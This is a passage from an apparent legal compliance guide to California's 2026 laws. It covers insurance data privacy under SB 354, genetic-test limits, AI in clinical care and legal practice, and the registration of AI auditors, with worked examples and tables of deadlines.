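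It protects California residents, and only in connection with insurance for personal, family or household purposes. Title insurance is exempt, as are health care providers and most health plans, which have their own medical privacy rules. Health insurers that the Insurance Department regulates, however, must comply.

Some suppliers are exempt too. A company that provides software or computing infrastructure and handles data at the insurer's direction is not a "third-party service provider", and neither is a registered data broker. A firm that photographs roofs from the air and sells the insurer a report on each house probably is a third-party service provider. An underwriting software vendor that combines the insurer's data with its own is harder to classify, so it would be safer to assume that the law applies.

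Agents and brokers have lighter duties if they use a client's information only to find and service coverage. They must give the client a short notice within 21 days and, on request, name every company that received the information. They can generally rely on the insurer to send the full privacy notice. The Commissioner must adopt regulations for agents and brokers by January 1, 2029, six months after the law takes effect, so a small agency may have to comply before the rules are final.

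### Privacy notices and consent

An insurer must send a stand-alone privacy notice within 21 calendar days of first collecting someone's information. The notice must describe:

- the categories of information, their sources and the purposes of using them
- the categories of people who may receive the information, and any foreign countries where they routinely receive it
- the person's rights to see, correct and delete information, to opt out of some sharing, and to get reasons for an adverse decision

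An email that only links to the notice doesn't satisfy this duty, because the person must be able to read all the required content without clicking. The insurer must also send a notice every year, though a shorter version is enough if its practices haven't changed and it doesn't share information for purposes that require consent or an opt-out. Existing customers get their first new notice when they renew.

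Whether the insurer needs permission to share information depends on the purpose:

| Purpose | What the insurer needs |
|---|---|
| Underwriting, servicing a policy, paying claims, detecting fraud or obeying the law | No permission |
| Marketing its own products, marketing other insurance or financial products to existing customers, or sharing with affiliates | Notice and a chance to opt out |
| Marketing products jointly with a bank or other financial institution | Notice and a chance to opt out; only name, contact address, age and account details |
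| Other marketing, research with unaffiliated companies, or any other disclosed purpose | Consent in advance |
| Selling personal information | Banned |

An insurer must let people choose separately for each purpose and withdraw consent as easily as they gave it. Accepting general terms of use or closing a pop-up does not count as consent. The insurer also can't raise someone's premium or refuse them coverage because of their privacy choices.

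The first row of the table includes actuarial studies for developing pricing models, testing underwriting algorithms and estimating a customer's lifetime value, roughly how much the company expects to earn from that person. Customers can't opt out of these uses.

The final law allows sensitive personal information, such as health records, precise location and ethnicity, to be used for insurance transactions and, if the person can opt out, for other disclosed purposes. Sharing must still satisfy the rules in the table. These rules are looser than some summaries suggest, and looser than the July version of the bill, which allowed only insurance transactions. The legislature left in a finding that insurers will use sensitive information "only" to provide the insurance a consumer requested, but section 791.13 is the operative text for insurers to follow.

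### Which law covers one homeowner's data

Suppose a homeowner in Sacramento browses an insurer's website in January 2027 and applies for home insurance a week later. The insurer buys an aerial photograph of the house, software rates the roof as badly worn, and the insurer refuses to cover her.

The existing IIPPA covers her application. It probably also covers the photograph and the roof rating once the insurer uses them to judge it, though the law's definition of personal information focuses on personal characteristics, and a roof is not obviously one. SB 354 will remove most of this doubt because it includes visual information that the insurer could reasonably link to a household. An image that anyone can see on a free mapping site might still be exempt as publicly available.

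The CCPA covers her earlier website visits if the insurer uses them for something other than an insurance transaction. CalPrivacy's regulations give nearly the same example, in which an insurer uses website visits by people who haven't applied for anything to target ads on other websites. The insurer must honor her opt-out and complete a CCPA risk assessment.

The IIPPA will probably govern most of this website data from July 2028, because SB 354 covers browsing history that a company handles "in the business of insurance". An insurer could then share a visitor's browsing history to market its own policies unless she had opted out, but it could not sell that history, even with her consent. A sale includes an exchange for any "valuable consideration", so an arrangement that lets an advertising company reuse the data for its own purposes may be illegal. Insurers should review their advertising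 contracts before July 2028.

| Data | Until June 30, 2028 | From July 1, 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance application | Existing IIPPA | New IIPPA |
| Aerial photograph and roof rating | Probably existing IIPPA | New IIPPA |
| Website visits before applying, used for ads | CCPA | Probably new IIPPA |
| Information for insuring a business | CCPA, if no exemption applies | CCPA, if no exemption applies |
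| Records of the insurer's own staff and job applicants | CCPA | CCPA |

CalPrivacy's ADMT rules don't apply to an insurer's decision to refuse someone coverage, even if no person reviewed it. An early draft included insurance among the significant decisions the rules cover, but CalPrivacy removed it. The rules can still apply to the insurer's hiring.

SB 354 may not completely end the shared jurisdiction. It overrides state privacy laws that are "inconsistent" with it and gives the Commissioner "primary" responsibility, but it has no equivalent of the CCPA's risk assessments. CalPrivacy could argue that a CCPA duty with no counterpart in insurance law is consistent with SB 354 and still applies. An insurer should check what the two regulators have decided before dropping its CCPA compliance program in 2028.

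### Explaining an adverse underwriting decision

An adverse underwriting decision includes refusing coverage, ending it, or charging more because of information that differs from what the customer provided. The existing IIPPA already entitles the homeowner to the reasons for her refusal and the information behind them. SB 354 sets out the procedure for similar decisions from July 2028:

1. The insurer gives the specific reasons in writing when it refuses, cancels or declines to renew home, car, or individual life, health or disability insurance. For some other decisions, it may instead tell the customer how to request the reasons.
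2. If the customer asks in writing within 90 business days, the insurer has 21 business days to provide the specific information that supports those reasons and the names and addresses of the institutions that supplied it.
3. The customer can ask the insurer to correct that information. The insurer has 30 business days to correct it or explain why it won't.
4. If the insurer refuses, the customer can file a statement of disagreement, which the insurer must keep with the disputed information and include whenever it discloses that information.

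"The photograph from March 3 shows missing shingles" would be a specific reason, and it would let the homeowner point out that the dark patches in it are solar panels. "Low roof score" is probably too vague. An insurer that buys ratings from a vendor should therefore make sure that its contract entitles it to the photograph and an explanation of the rating.

These rights apply whether a person or an algorithm made the decision. SB 354 has no rule specifically on automated decisions, so the homeowner has no right under it to have a person review the decision, to opt out of automated underwriting or to be told that software decided. Correcting the photograph's description doesn't oblige the insurer to reconsider her application, although an insurer that ignored the correction would have trouble defending its original reason.

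The law also bars an insurer from making an adverse decision, such as refusing someone, merely because another insurer refused them or because they once had to use the FAIR Plan, California's home insurer of last resort. The insurer may still use further information from the earlier insurer. Underwriting software could easily break this rule if "previously refused" is one of its inputs.

### Keeping and deleting information

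Insurers may keep personal information only as long as is reasonably necessary and proportionate for a permitted purpose. From July 2028, they must have a written retention policy and schedule. Starting in 2032, they must review the policy and their records at least every three years and securely delete, destroy or de-identify what they no longer need. They may keep claims histories, fraud records and anything another law requires them to keep.

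Many insurers have old computer systems that can't delete one person's record without affecting others. SB 354 exempts insurers from deleting records where deletion isn't reasonably feasible, but they can't introduce another such system after the law takes effect. The exemption ends in July 2035, except for systems physically isolated from any network with an internet connection.

The definition of personal information covers information in AI systems that can output it. If an insurer trains a model on claims files and the model can reproduce a customer's medical details, deleting the original file may not be enough. SB 354 doesn't specify how to delete information from a model. Removing names and medical details before training would be easier for the insurer than retraining the model later.

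Cars can store personal information, such as paired phones and past destinations. An insurer that takes ownership of a wrecked car must restore its factory settings before selling it, unless damage or a safety hazard prevents this.

### Contracts with suppliers

An insurer must have written procedures for choosing and overseeing its service providers. A contract that the parties sign, amend or renew after July 1, 2028 must specify what information the provider will handle, why and for how long. It must also require the provider to:

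- keep the information confidential and secure, and use it only as the contract permits
- promptly report security incidents to both the insurer and the Commissioner
- help with customers' requests and prove its own compliance when the insurer asks
- impose similar duties on subcontractors
- delete the information when the work ends, unless a law requires it to keep the information

A five-year contract signed in June 2028 could remain exempt from these requirements until 2033 if it isn't amended. The supplier would still have to comply with the rest of SB 354, but the insurer would lack contractual rights it may need. For example, the insurer has 30 business days to answer a customer's request for information that its supplier may hold. Insurers should start adding the required terms when contracts come up for renewal in 2027.

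### Dates and penalties

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| January 1, 2027 | AB 1798's limits on genetic tests take effect |
| July 1, 2028 | SB 354 replaces the existing IIPPA |
| January 1, 2029 | Deadline for the Commissioner's regulations on agents and brokers |
| January 1, 2032 | Reviews of stored records begin, at least every three years |
| July 1, 2035 | Exception for old computer systems largely ends |

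A sentence near the end of SB 354 makes "this article" inoperative on July 1, 2028. That phrase refers to the old IIPPA, so the sentence does not cancel the new one.

After a hearing, the Commissioner can fine a company that knew, or should have known, that it was breaking the law. The fine is at least $5,000 per violation, up to a total of $1 million for multiple violations. A company that disobeys an order to stop faces a fine of at least $15,000 per violation, or at least $50,000 if violations are its general business practice, and may lose its license.

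Individuals can ask a court to enforce their rights to see and correct information and to get reasons for an adverse decision. They can recover their actual losses if a company unlawfully discloses their information. The court may award legal fees to whichever side wins, which could discourage people with small losses from suing.

### The arguments over SB 354

Insurance Commissioner Ricardo Lara, who sponsored the bill, argued that the lawmakers who wrote the 1980 law could not have foreseen how much information insurers would collect or how quickly they would exchange it. He also pointed to hacking, citing 325,291 victims of data breaches in California between 2017 and 2021 and losses of more than $3.7 billion. Those figures aren't specific to insurers, so they are weak evidence of how well insurers protect data. His point about the law's age is stronger, since lawmakers in 1980 could not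 have planned for aerial roof ratings or website tracking.

Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group, cited General Motors, which shared driving data with the data company LexisNexis Risk Solutions and hurt some drivers' insurance as a result. SB 354 would not directly stop a carmaker from doing this, because its ban on data sales applies to insurers and their service providers. But an insurer that buys driving data would need a proportionate reason to collect it and would have to disclose its sources.

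Insurers objected most strongly to rules that treated using information internally the same as sharing it with other companies. They feared they would need advance consent for routine work and said some of the requirements would be stricter than the European Union's. They also wanted California to wait for a model law that the National Association of Insurance Commissioners expects to finish in 2027. The legislature didn't wait, but it met much of the industry's objection by separating internal use from sharing and dropping most of the new rights to sue.

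Independent agents complained that a local agency would have the same duties as a global insurer. American Agents Alliance's *SB 354 Update* warned members of "costly new privacy compliance requirements". The agents' complaint was largely justified under the June version of the bill. The final law makes substantial concessions to agents, but it still lacks a small-business exemption like the CCPA's.

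Technology companies worried about suppliers that serve insurers, banks and hospitals at once. The final text applies to a supplier only for its insurance work. It also requires the Commissioner to avoid conflicts with CalPrivacy's regulations where reasonably possible, which should reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

### Genetic tests in life and disability insurance

Newsom signed AB 1798 on September 30, 2026, and it became Chapter 897. Federal law stops health insurers from discriminating on the basis of genetic information, but it doesn't cover life or disability insurance. Earlier California law limited when life and disability insurers could require a genetic test but, according to a California Legislature analysis, did not stop them from considering genetic information in underwriting.

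Under the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1798* (2026), a life or disability insurer may not require a genetic test, ask whether an applicant or relative has taken one, or use a result to refuse coverage or raise the price. It may use a result only if all of these conditions are met:

- The result is in the applicant's medical record, and the insurer has authorized access to that record.
- The test is not one that companies sell directly to consumers.
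- The purpose is to rule out an adverse finding based on the medical record.
- The applicant has given informed, written consent or has provided the result to the insurer.

Suppose an applicant's medical record notes that her mother had Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disorder. If a clinic's test shows that the applicant didn't inherit it, the insurer may use that result in her favor if she consents. If the test shows she did inherit it but she has no symptoms, the insurer can't use the result against her. It can still consider a disease that a doctor has diagnosed, even if the diagnosis relied on a genetic test.

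The ban also covers indirect use. An insurer that feeds whole medical records into underwriting software should remove genetic results first, or it may be unable to show that the results had no effect on the price. Knowing or habitual violations can bring administrative penalties of $15,000 to $100,000 each, plus civil penalties paid to the person who took the test.

Life insurers opposed an earlier version of the law that also covered biomarkers, which are measurable signs of health or disease. InsuranceNewsNet's *Assemblymember Wilson Introduces Legislation to Protect Californians From Genetic and Biomarker Discrimination* describes that version. The final law doesn't restrict biomarkers generally, so an insurer can still consider an ordinary cholesterol test.

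AB 1798 also amends the existing IIPPA to limit how other insurers and agents seek and use genetic information. Because Newsom signed it after SB 354, its amendments carry over into the new IIPPA in 2028.

### Health insurers' coverage decisions

Since January 1, 2025, SB 1120 has covered health plans and health insurers that use AI or other software to decide whether care is medically necessary, including those that hire another company to do this work. The rules are in Health and Safety Code section 1367.01 for health plans and Insurance Code section 10123.135 for insurers.

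The software may not deny, delay or change care on the basis of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent to judge the clinical issues, may do that. The software must use the patient's own medical history and circumstances, not solely data about groups of patients. The plan or insurer must periodically review the software's performance and let regulators inspect the software.

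If a doctor requests an MRI for a patient with back pain, software can approve it immediately, because SB 1120 restricts denials, delays and changes, not approvals. If the software recommends refusal because most similar patients recover without a scan, a qualified professional must consider this patient's records and the doctor's reasons before deciding. Approving refusals in bulk without opening the files does not meet this requirement.

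SB 1120 gives patients more protection from automated decisions than SB 354 gives homeowners, who have no right to human review.

### The Insurance Department's guidance on bias

The Insurance Department issued Bulletin 2022-5 in June 2022, after complaints of racial bias in insurers' marketing, pricing, underwriting and claims handling. The department was concerned, in part, that insurers were singling out claims from certain inner-city ZIP codes for fraud investigation. The bulletin warns that AI can produce unfair discrimination even when nobody intends it. It tells insurers to check that a tool complies with the law before using it, and to give consumers specific reasons for adverse underwriting decisions.

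The bulletin interprets existing law and doesn't prescribe a bias test. An insurer that uses the aerial roof software could compare refusal rates across neighborhoods, then check whether the roofs it refused were in worse condition. If the rates differ widely without a matching difference in risk, that would be a reason to stop using the software.

Insurers may be able to test underwriting software more easily than employers can test software that scores staff. SB 354 treats actuarial studies that test underwriting algorithms as insurance transactions, so it appears to let an insurer use customers' ethnicity for such tests without asking their permission. SB 947 has no similar allowance for inferring employees' ethnicity, so an insurer should not use the same method on its own staff.

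Insurers must follow SB 947's other rules, for example when software scores their claims adjusters. AB 1609 may also cover a large insurer's support chatbot.

### Insurance against claims by employees

Employment practices liability insurance pays an employer's legal costs and damages when employees sue over discrimination, retaliation or wrongful dismissal. SB 947 doesn't take effect until July 2027, so insurers have seen no claims under it, and it isn't yet clear how they will change their policies. An employer that uses software to discipline or dismiss staff should check its coverage before the law takes effect.

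The policy may not pay for a violation of SB 947 itself. Many policies exclude government fines and penalties, and California law bars insurance for an employer's willful wrongdoing (Insurance Code section 533). Coverage is more likely to matter when the same dismissal also leads to a discrimination lawsuit. Policies commonly exclude claims under layoff-notice laws, so an employer may not be covered for a faulty SB 951 notice.

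Some insurers have begun to exclude AI from other kinds of business insurance. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The insurer W.R. Berkley drafted a much broader AI exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional services. A similar exclusion in an employment policy could remove coverage for an ordinary dismissal claim just because software had flagged the employee.

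If the Ohio retailer renews its policy in spring 2027, it should ask the insurer to confirm in writing that the policy covers discrimination and dismissal claims involving automated systems. It should also check for exclusions for biometric data, which could matter if the software analyzes faces or voices.

The insurer may ask how the retailer reviews the software's recommendations. The retailer's SB 947 decision files would help it answer. The retailer should answer accurately, because an insurer may be able to cancel a policy retroactively if the application contained an important false statement. If managers usually approve flags without checking them, the retailer should fix that before telling an insurer that a person reviews every decision.

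The retailer's contract with its software vendor should also give the retailer access to the data behind each score and the results of bias tests, and require the vendor to give notice of major changes to the software. It should specify who pays if a software defect leads to a lawsuit. Because the vendor may be unable to pay, the retailer should ask for proof of the vendor's insurance and check that policy for AI exclusions.

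## Using AI in health care and legal practice

On September 30, 2026, Newsom signed AB 1979 and SB 503, two of the four bills on AI in clinical care, and vetoed the other two. From January 1, 2027, hospitals and doctors' offices must ensure that only licensed people do work that requires a license, and must reduce bias in the software they use for advice. A separate law, SB 574, limits what lawyers can delegate to AI.

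| Bill | Outcome | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| AB 1979 | Signed, Chapter 854 | Clinicians' judgment; confidentiality of health chatbots |
| SB 503 | Signed, Chapter 857 | Bias in clinical decision support systems |
| AB 2575 | Vetoed | Retaliation against staff who override software; a defense in lawsuits |
| SB 903 | Vetoed | AI in psychotherapy |

Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) summarizes Newsom's messages vetoing AB 2575 and SB 903. He objected that AB 2575 would have the Labor Commissioner decide questions about clinical standards, which are outside that office's expertise. He found SB 903's restrictions too broad, including its requirement that a professional approve routine screening results, and invited more work on the subject.

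Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care* counts three new health care laws rather than two because it includes AB 1609, the customer-service law.

### Who must comply

AB 1979 and SB 503 both apply to health facilities, clinics, and physicians' solo and group practices, regardless of size. Neither bill covers a dentist or psychologist with a private office, although both cover a clinic that employs one.

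SB 503 also applies to developers, meaning anyone who creates or makes major changes to a clinical decision support system for sale or public use. A hospital can be both a developer and a deployer, for example if it adapts a vendor's system and sells the result to other hospitals.

The two laws define a clinical decision support system as AI whose output aids clinical decisions about diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care. This definition is wider than Reed Smith's description of these systems as alerts based on a patient's electronic record. It would include software that analyzes an X-ray without using that record. The laws exclude software for booking appointments or taking payments, as long as the task doesn't require a professional license. They probably don't exclude a booking tool that chooses patients for same-day appointments based on how sick they are.

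### Keeping licensed work with licensed people

AB 1979 requires a health care provider to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that licensed staff can exercise independent professional judgment when software informs their care, according to the chaptered text in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026). The law doesn't list the steps or use the word "override", but clinicians can't exercise independent judgment if they can't depart from a recommendation. A written policy that allows disagreement won't help much if the nurse must click "accept" to continue. A hospital should give staff a way to reject a recommendation and record why, and enough time to examine the patient first.

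The law also prohibits using AI to do either of these things:

- independently perform a clinical function that the law reserves for a licensed person
- direct, guide, supervise or instruct unlicensed staff in performing such a function

Trainees may use AI as part of a supervised course. The law also exempts documentation and communication that involve no professional judgment, such as reminders.

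AB 1979 doesn't list the reserved functions, so a hospital has to look them up in each profession's licensing law. Medical assistants, for example, are unlicensed in California. If a clinic's software shows a medical assistant how to assess a caller's chest pain and whether the caller can wait until Monday, the software is directing an unlicensed person in work reserved for a nurse or doctor. A nurse may use the same software for the same call.

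AB 1979 doesn't define "independently" either, which matters most for products designed to work without a clinician. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized IDx-DR, a system that detects diabetic eye disease without a specialist interpreting the image. AB 1979 has no exception for FDA-authorized devices. Until a licensing board or court clarifies this, a clinic should have a licensed clinician review each result before anyone treats it as a diagnosis.

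The Medical Board or the Osteopathic Medical Board handles violations by physicians. Other licensing boards can seek an injunction if a violation amounts to practicing without a license. AB 1979's rules on clinical care set no fine of their own and give patients and staff no new right to sue.

### Health chatbots and medical confidentiality

AB 1979 also brings health care chatbots under the Confidentiality of Medical Information Act, California's main medical privacy law. A chatbot qualifies if it uses generative AI to hold human-like conversations, its maker markets it as supporting health services, and it uses people's health information to provide that support. A general chatbot that someone asks about a rash doesn't qualify unless its maker markets it that way.

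A company that offers such a chatbot to help people manage their health information, or to diagnose or treat them, must meet the same confidentiality standards as a doctor's office. It generally can't sell medical information or use it for marketing without the patient's authorization. A violation that causes economic loss or personal injury is a misdemeanor.

It is not entirely clear whether wellness data counts as medical information under the Act. The law defines "health care chatbot information" to include wellness, but doesn't add "health care chatbot information" to the Act's definition of medical information. A user's symptoms plainly qualify because they concern a physical condition. Sleep and exercise habits qualify less clearly, and a company would find it simpler to protect the whole conversation than to sort it sentence by sentence.

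### Reducing bias in clinical software

Under SB 503, developers and deployers must make reasonable efforts to identify systems with a known or reasonably foreseeable risk of biased impact. The chaptered text in GovBuddy's *SB 503* (2026) defines biased impact as an adverse effect on a person's access to care, quality of care or health because of a protected characteristic. The protected characteristics, taken from Civil Code section 51, include race, sex, disability and primary language. They don't include age, so SB 503 may not cover a system that works badly for older patients unless the poor performance is also linked to disability or another listed characteristic.

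For each system with such a risk, the developer must make reasonable efforts to reduce it. It must also give the hospital or clinic a statement of the system's intended uses and risks, with documentation that covers:

- the types of training data and, where known, how well they represent different groups
- how the developer checked the suitability of its data
- how it evaluated the system's performance, limitations and bias
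- the expected benefits and outputs
- the known risks of bias and what the developer did about them
- how to use and monitor the system, and anything else needed to understand its output

The developer may rely on recognized industry standards or the results of regular impact assessments to meet these documentation duties. It must provide the documents at the first sale or on request, whichever comes first, and again after material updates. A hospital that bought its software in 2024 can request them. Reed Smith expects hospitals to welcome this duty because developers have generally been unwilling to share such information.

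The hospital must then monitor the system regularly and take proportionate steps against bias. SB 503 doesn't specify a method or a frequency. The hospital has its own duty to look for risky systems, even if the vendor tells it nothing.

A hospital that builds a system only for its own use doesn't have to write the vendor's documentation if equivalent information is readily available to it. SB 503 as enacted doesn't require the annual reports to the state described in GovBuddy's summary of an older version. It also sets no penalty, and complying with it is not a defense to a discrimination claim.

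### What AB 2575 would have added

Neither of AB 2575's two parts is law. The first would have barred employers from retaliating against workers who provide direct patient care "based solely on" their decision to override or rely on clinical software. A worker could have complained to the Labor Commissioner, according to the enrolled text in GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026).

Under the bill, workers would still have had to meet the standard of care, and a hospital could have disciplined a nurse for careless treatment, whether or not the nurse had overridden anything. The California Hospital Association, which opposed the bill, made a misleading claim that the bill would have prevented hospitals from acting against a worker "even when a patient is harmed".

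Newsom's objection is better, though lawmakers had tried to address it. Under the bill, the Labor Commissioner would not have had to decide whether a worker had met clinical standards. But if a hospital claimed it had fired a nurse for a dangerous decision rather than for the override, the Commissioner would have had to judge whether to believe the hospital. That is hard to do without some view of whether the decision was dangerous.

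The second part concerned lawsuits over harm to patients. Defendants sometimes argue that a later event was a "superseding cause" that broke the link between their conduct and the injury. AB 2575 would have stopped developers and deployers from arguing that a clinician's failure to override the software was such a cause. They could still have presented evidence that the clinician was partly at fault. Nonalgorithmic notes that the veto message doesn't discuss this provision, so Newsom's view of it is unknown.

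Because of the veto, developers and hospitals can still argue that the doctor who followed the AI is to blame. A 2025 law, AB 316, already stops them from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously (Civil Code section 1714.46). Blaming the doctor may often fail, since a later mistake usually breaks the chain of causation only if it was hard to foresee, and vendors sell this software expecting doctors to follow it.

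### A nurse who disagrees with a discharge recommendation

A hospital in Fresno might use software to predict which patients can safely go home. In September 2027, the software might recommend discharging a man who is recovering from pneumonia, but his nurse finds that he is confused and gets breathless walking to the door.

| Who | Duties |
|---|---|
| Hospital | Let the nurse and doctor use their own judgment; keep the software from ordering the discharge itself; monitor it for bias and respond to any risk |
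| Vendor | Make reasonable efforts to identify and reduce foreseeable bias; give the hospital the required statement and documentation |
| Nurse | Under existing professional rules, assess the patient, tell the doctor about the problem and record it |

AB 1979 gives the nurse no new duties and no power to cancel a discharge. It also doesn't decide whose view prevails if the doctor examines the man and agrees with the software. In that case, both clinicians have used their judgment, and the hospital's ordinary procedure for raising safety concerns applies. The hospital has a problem if the doctor approves the software's whole discharge list every morning without seeing anyone, because the software is making the decisions.

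The nurse's objection may also reveal bias in the software. Perhaps the man speaks Hmong, and the software relies on notes from conversations held without an interpreter. The hospital should compare how often patients with different primary languages return within 30 days of a recommended discharge. If the rates differ, it could ask the vendor what its testing found and require an interpreter before staff act on a recommendation.

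#### If the hospital disciplines the nurse

The nurse can't bring the special complaint that AB 2575 would have created, but an older law, Health and Safety Code section 1278.5, bars hospitals from retaliating against staff who report concerns about patient safety. It presumes retaliation if a hospital knows about a report and acts against the person who made it within 120 days. Because the law protects reporting, a nurse who rejects a recommendation without telling anyone has a weaker claim than one who also tells a supervisor in writing.

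If the hospital's software counts the nurse's overrides and flags the nurse for discipline, SB 947's rules on corroboration and notice may also apply. A hospital that sets targets for how rarely nurses override the software would struggle to show that it took reasonable steps under AB 1979.

#### If the patient goes home and is harmed

The man could sue the hospital, the doctor and the vendor. None of them could argue that the AI acted on its own. The vendor could argue that the doctor should have overruled the recommendation, and the nurse's note would support that argument. Blaming the nurse wouldn't help the hospital much, because employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence. The hospital's best evidence would be records showing that staff could and regularly did reject the software's advice.

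### The vetoed bill on AI in psychotherapy

SB 903 would have limited AI in psychotherapy to administrative and supporting work. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 903* (2026) describes concern about people relying on "AI therapists" without clinical oversight. The enrolled text in GovBuddy's *SB 903* (2026) would have required a licensed professional to review and approve AI's therapeutic decisions, diagnoses, treatment plans and detection of emotions. It would also have barred companies from advertising companion chatbots as therapists and required patients' consent before AI recorded or transcribed a session.

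A depression questionnaire illustrates Newsom's concern about screening. SB 903 would have let AI ask the questions, add up the score and send it to a professional, but someone would have had to approve before AI could use a high score to move the patient to the front of the line. This requirement would have protected patients from a bad decision by software, but it could also have delayed care at a clinic with few staff.

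The legislature passed SB 903 with only one vote against it in the final floor votes, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026). LegiScan lists the veto as pending in the Senate, but the two-year session ended on November 30, so a new version would have to go through the legislature from the start.

Some of what SB 903 would have banned remains illegal under other laws. A therapist who records a private session still needs the patient's consent under Penal Code section 632, and the resulting notes remain confidential. SB 1119 will restrict companion chatbots that try to treat children. A company that operates nationally must also follow Illinois's 2025 law, which Tobey and colleagues note has a similar title and subject.

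### How the new laws fit with older health AI rules

AB 3030, a 2024 law, applies when a hospital, clinic or doctor's office uses generative AI to write messages about a patient's health. Each message must include a disclaimer that AI generated it and explain how to reach a person, unless a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed it. The law doesn't cover messages about appointments or bills.

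AI can send a message like "Your test results are ready" on its own because it involves no professional judgment. But "Your potassium is high, so stop taking your blood pressure tablets" is medical advice, which AB 1979 bars AI from giving independently, even with a disclaimer. If a doctor reviews and approves that message, it satisfies both laws. The safest policy is to have a clinician review any message that interprets a result or recommends treatment.

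AB 489, which has applied since January 1, 2026, prohibits AI products from implying that they hold a health care license or that a licensed person is providing the care. It covers a product's advertising and its behavior, and applies to developers and deployers. A hospital that calls its chatbot "Nurse Ana" risks violating the law, as does a company whose app introduces itself as a psychologist. Each use of a forbidden term is a separate violation. Renaming the chatbot won't make its medical advice lawful, because AB 1979 separately restricts what a hospital lets an AI product do.

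### Lawyers' use of generative AI

SB 574 applies a similar principle to legal work. The California governor's office summarizes the signed law as a ban on "fully handing over core legal work" to AI, and gives legal judgment and writing briefs as examples. The word "fully" suggests that a lawyer may use an AI draft but must review and take responsibility for it.

The version of SB 574 that the Senate passed in January 2026 also set out these duties, which a firm should confirm in the chaptered text:

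- **Confidentiality.** Do not enter confidential, personally identifying or other nonpublic information into a public generative AI system.
- **Checking output.** Take reasonable steps to verify what the system produces, correct errors and remove biased content.
- **Citations.** Do not file a court paper containing a citation that the responsible lawyer hasn't personally read and verified.

That version would also have barred arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI, which matters to companies whose contracts send disputes to arbitration.

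Most of these duties already apply, so a law firm has little reason to wait for January. California lawyers must protect clients' secrets, supervise their staff and be truthful to courts. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for a brief in which 21 of 23 quotations from earlier cases were false. The lawyer had used ChatGPT to improve the writing and hadn't checked the result.

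A firm should have someone open every cited case in a legal database, confirm that it exists, and check that it supports the point and contains any quotation attributed to it. Asking a second AI tool to check the first isn't enough, because the responsible lawyer has to do the reading. The final check should come after the last AI edit, since a tool asked only to shorten a paragraph can still change a citation.

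#### Company legal departments

In-house lawyers have the same professional duties as lawyers at firms. If a lawyer for the Ohio retailer pastes a confidential layoff plan into a free chatbot, the provider may be able to keep it or train on it. A business account is safer if the contract forbids training on the retailer's data, limits how long the provider keeps it and restricts who can see it. The legal department should check the contract for these protections before approving the tool, because some paid accounts lack them.

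Contract software may be taking over legal judgment if it accepts a supplier's liability terms and returns the contract without a lawyer seeing it. A tool that only marks unusual clauses and suggests changes leaves the decision to the lawyer. The department could allow automatic approval of terms a lawyer has already chosen and send everything else to a person.

SB 574 regulates lawyers, so it doesn't directly cover a human resources manager who drafts a dismissal letter with a chatbot. A lawyer who approves the letter is responsible for checking it.

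### AB 1651 and the State Bar

Newsom also signed AB 1651, by Assemblymember Diane Dixon. *Governor Newsom signs legislation 8.22.2026* (Governor of California, 2026) lists the bill under the title "State Bar of California: artificial intelligence". The title suggests duties for the State Bar, which licenses and disciplines the state's lawyers, rather than for law firms, but doesn't specify them. Firms should check the chaptered text for anything the State Bar must later require of its members, such as training.

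## Choosing an AI auditor or verifier

On September 9, 2026, Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which regulate firms that assess other companies' AI. Neither law requires any company to hire such a firm. SB 813 will let the state designate some assessors as independent verification organizations (IVOs), and AB 1405 will require AI auditors to register from January 1, 2029.

### What each law sets up

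The Government Operations Agency, which includes the state's Department of Technology, will run both programs.

An IVO is an AI auditor that the agency recognizes as expert in assessing AI's risks and choosing how to measure them. The agency has until January 1, 2028 to develop application requirements, criteria for choosing IVOs, and procedures for suspending or ending a designation, according to the chaptered text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The law sets no deadline for designating the first IVO, although *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the state must certify verifiers by January 1, 2028.

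AB 1405 concerns "covered AI audits", which examine the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. Once the registry opens, nobody may offer, sell or conduct one without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A review of whether the Ohio retailer's managers corroborate dismissal flags under SB 947 would be a covered AI audit, but a general test of how often a chatbot gets facts wrong probably wouldn't be. An IVO that only assesses risks may not need to register, but one that also sells compliance audits must.

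| | SB 813 | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors covered | Those that want IVO status | All that offer, sell or conduct covered AI audits |
| Main date | January 1, 2028, for the agency's criteria | January 1, 2029, for the registry and the ban on unregistered audits |
| Payment by the client | Market rates, never conditional on the results | Reasonable compensation |
| Report to the client | No set contents | Signed report with set contents |
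| Report to the state | Yearly, on methods, governance and funding | Registration details, with material changes within 90 days |
| Sanction | Suspension or loss of designation | Removal from the registry and referral to the Attorney General |

AB 1405 has the more detailed independence rules:

- An auditor may not audit a company if it has a financial, business, employment or other tie that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence.
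- It may not evaluate its own work, such as a control that it designed or operated for the client.
- It may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had a job at the client with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.
- Individual auditors may not seek or accept a job with the client while they are working on the audit.

Under the final law, auditors can take a job with a client the day after the audit ends. An earlier version would have made them wait 12 months.

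The auditor's report must include the scope, the results, the evidence for them and, where appropriate, suggested fixes for deficiencies. It must also cover whether the company followed its own safety protocols and what the auditor could not check. The auditor must keep the report and the evidence for at least 10 years. Neither law makes the findings public, since an IVO's yearly report covers its methods rather than its results.

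Licensed accountants must register too, but they can follow their own profession's standards on independence and reporting. There is no similar provision for lawyers, so a law firm that reviews a client's AI controls may be conducting a covered AI audit. Read literally, the ban also applies to a company's internal auditors, because the definition of a covered AI audit doesn't mention outside clients. The legislature almost certainly didn't intend this, since only people who assess AI for someone else can register as auditors. The agency may adopt regulations, and companies with internal audit teams may want to ask it to clarify whether the ban applies to them.

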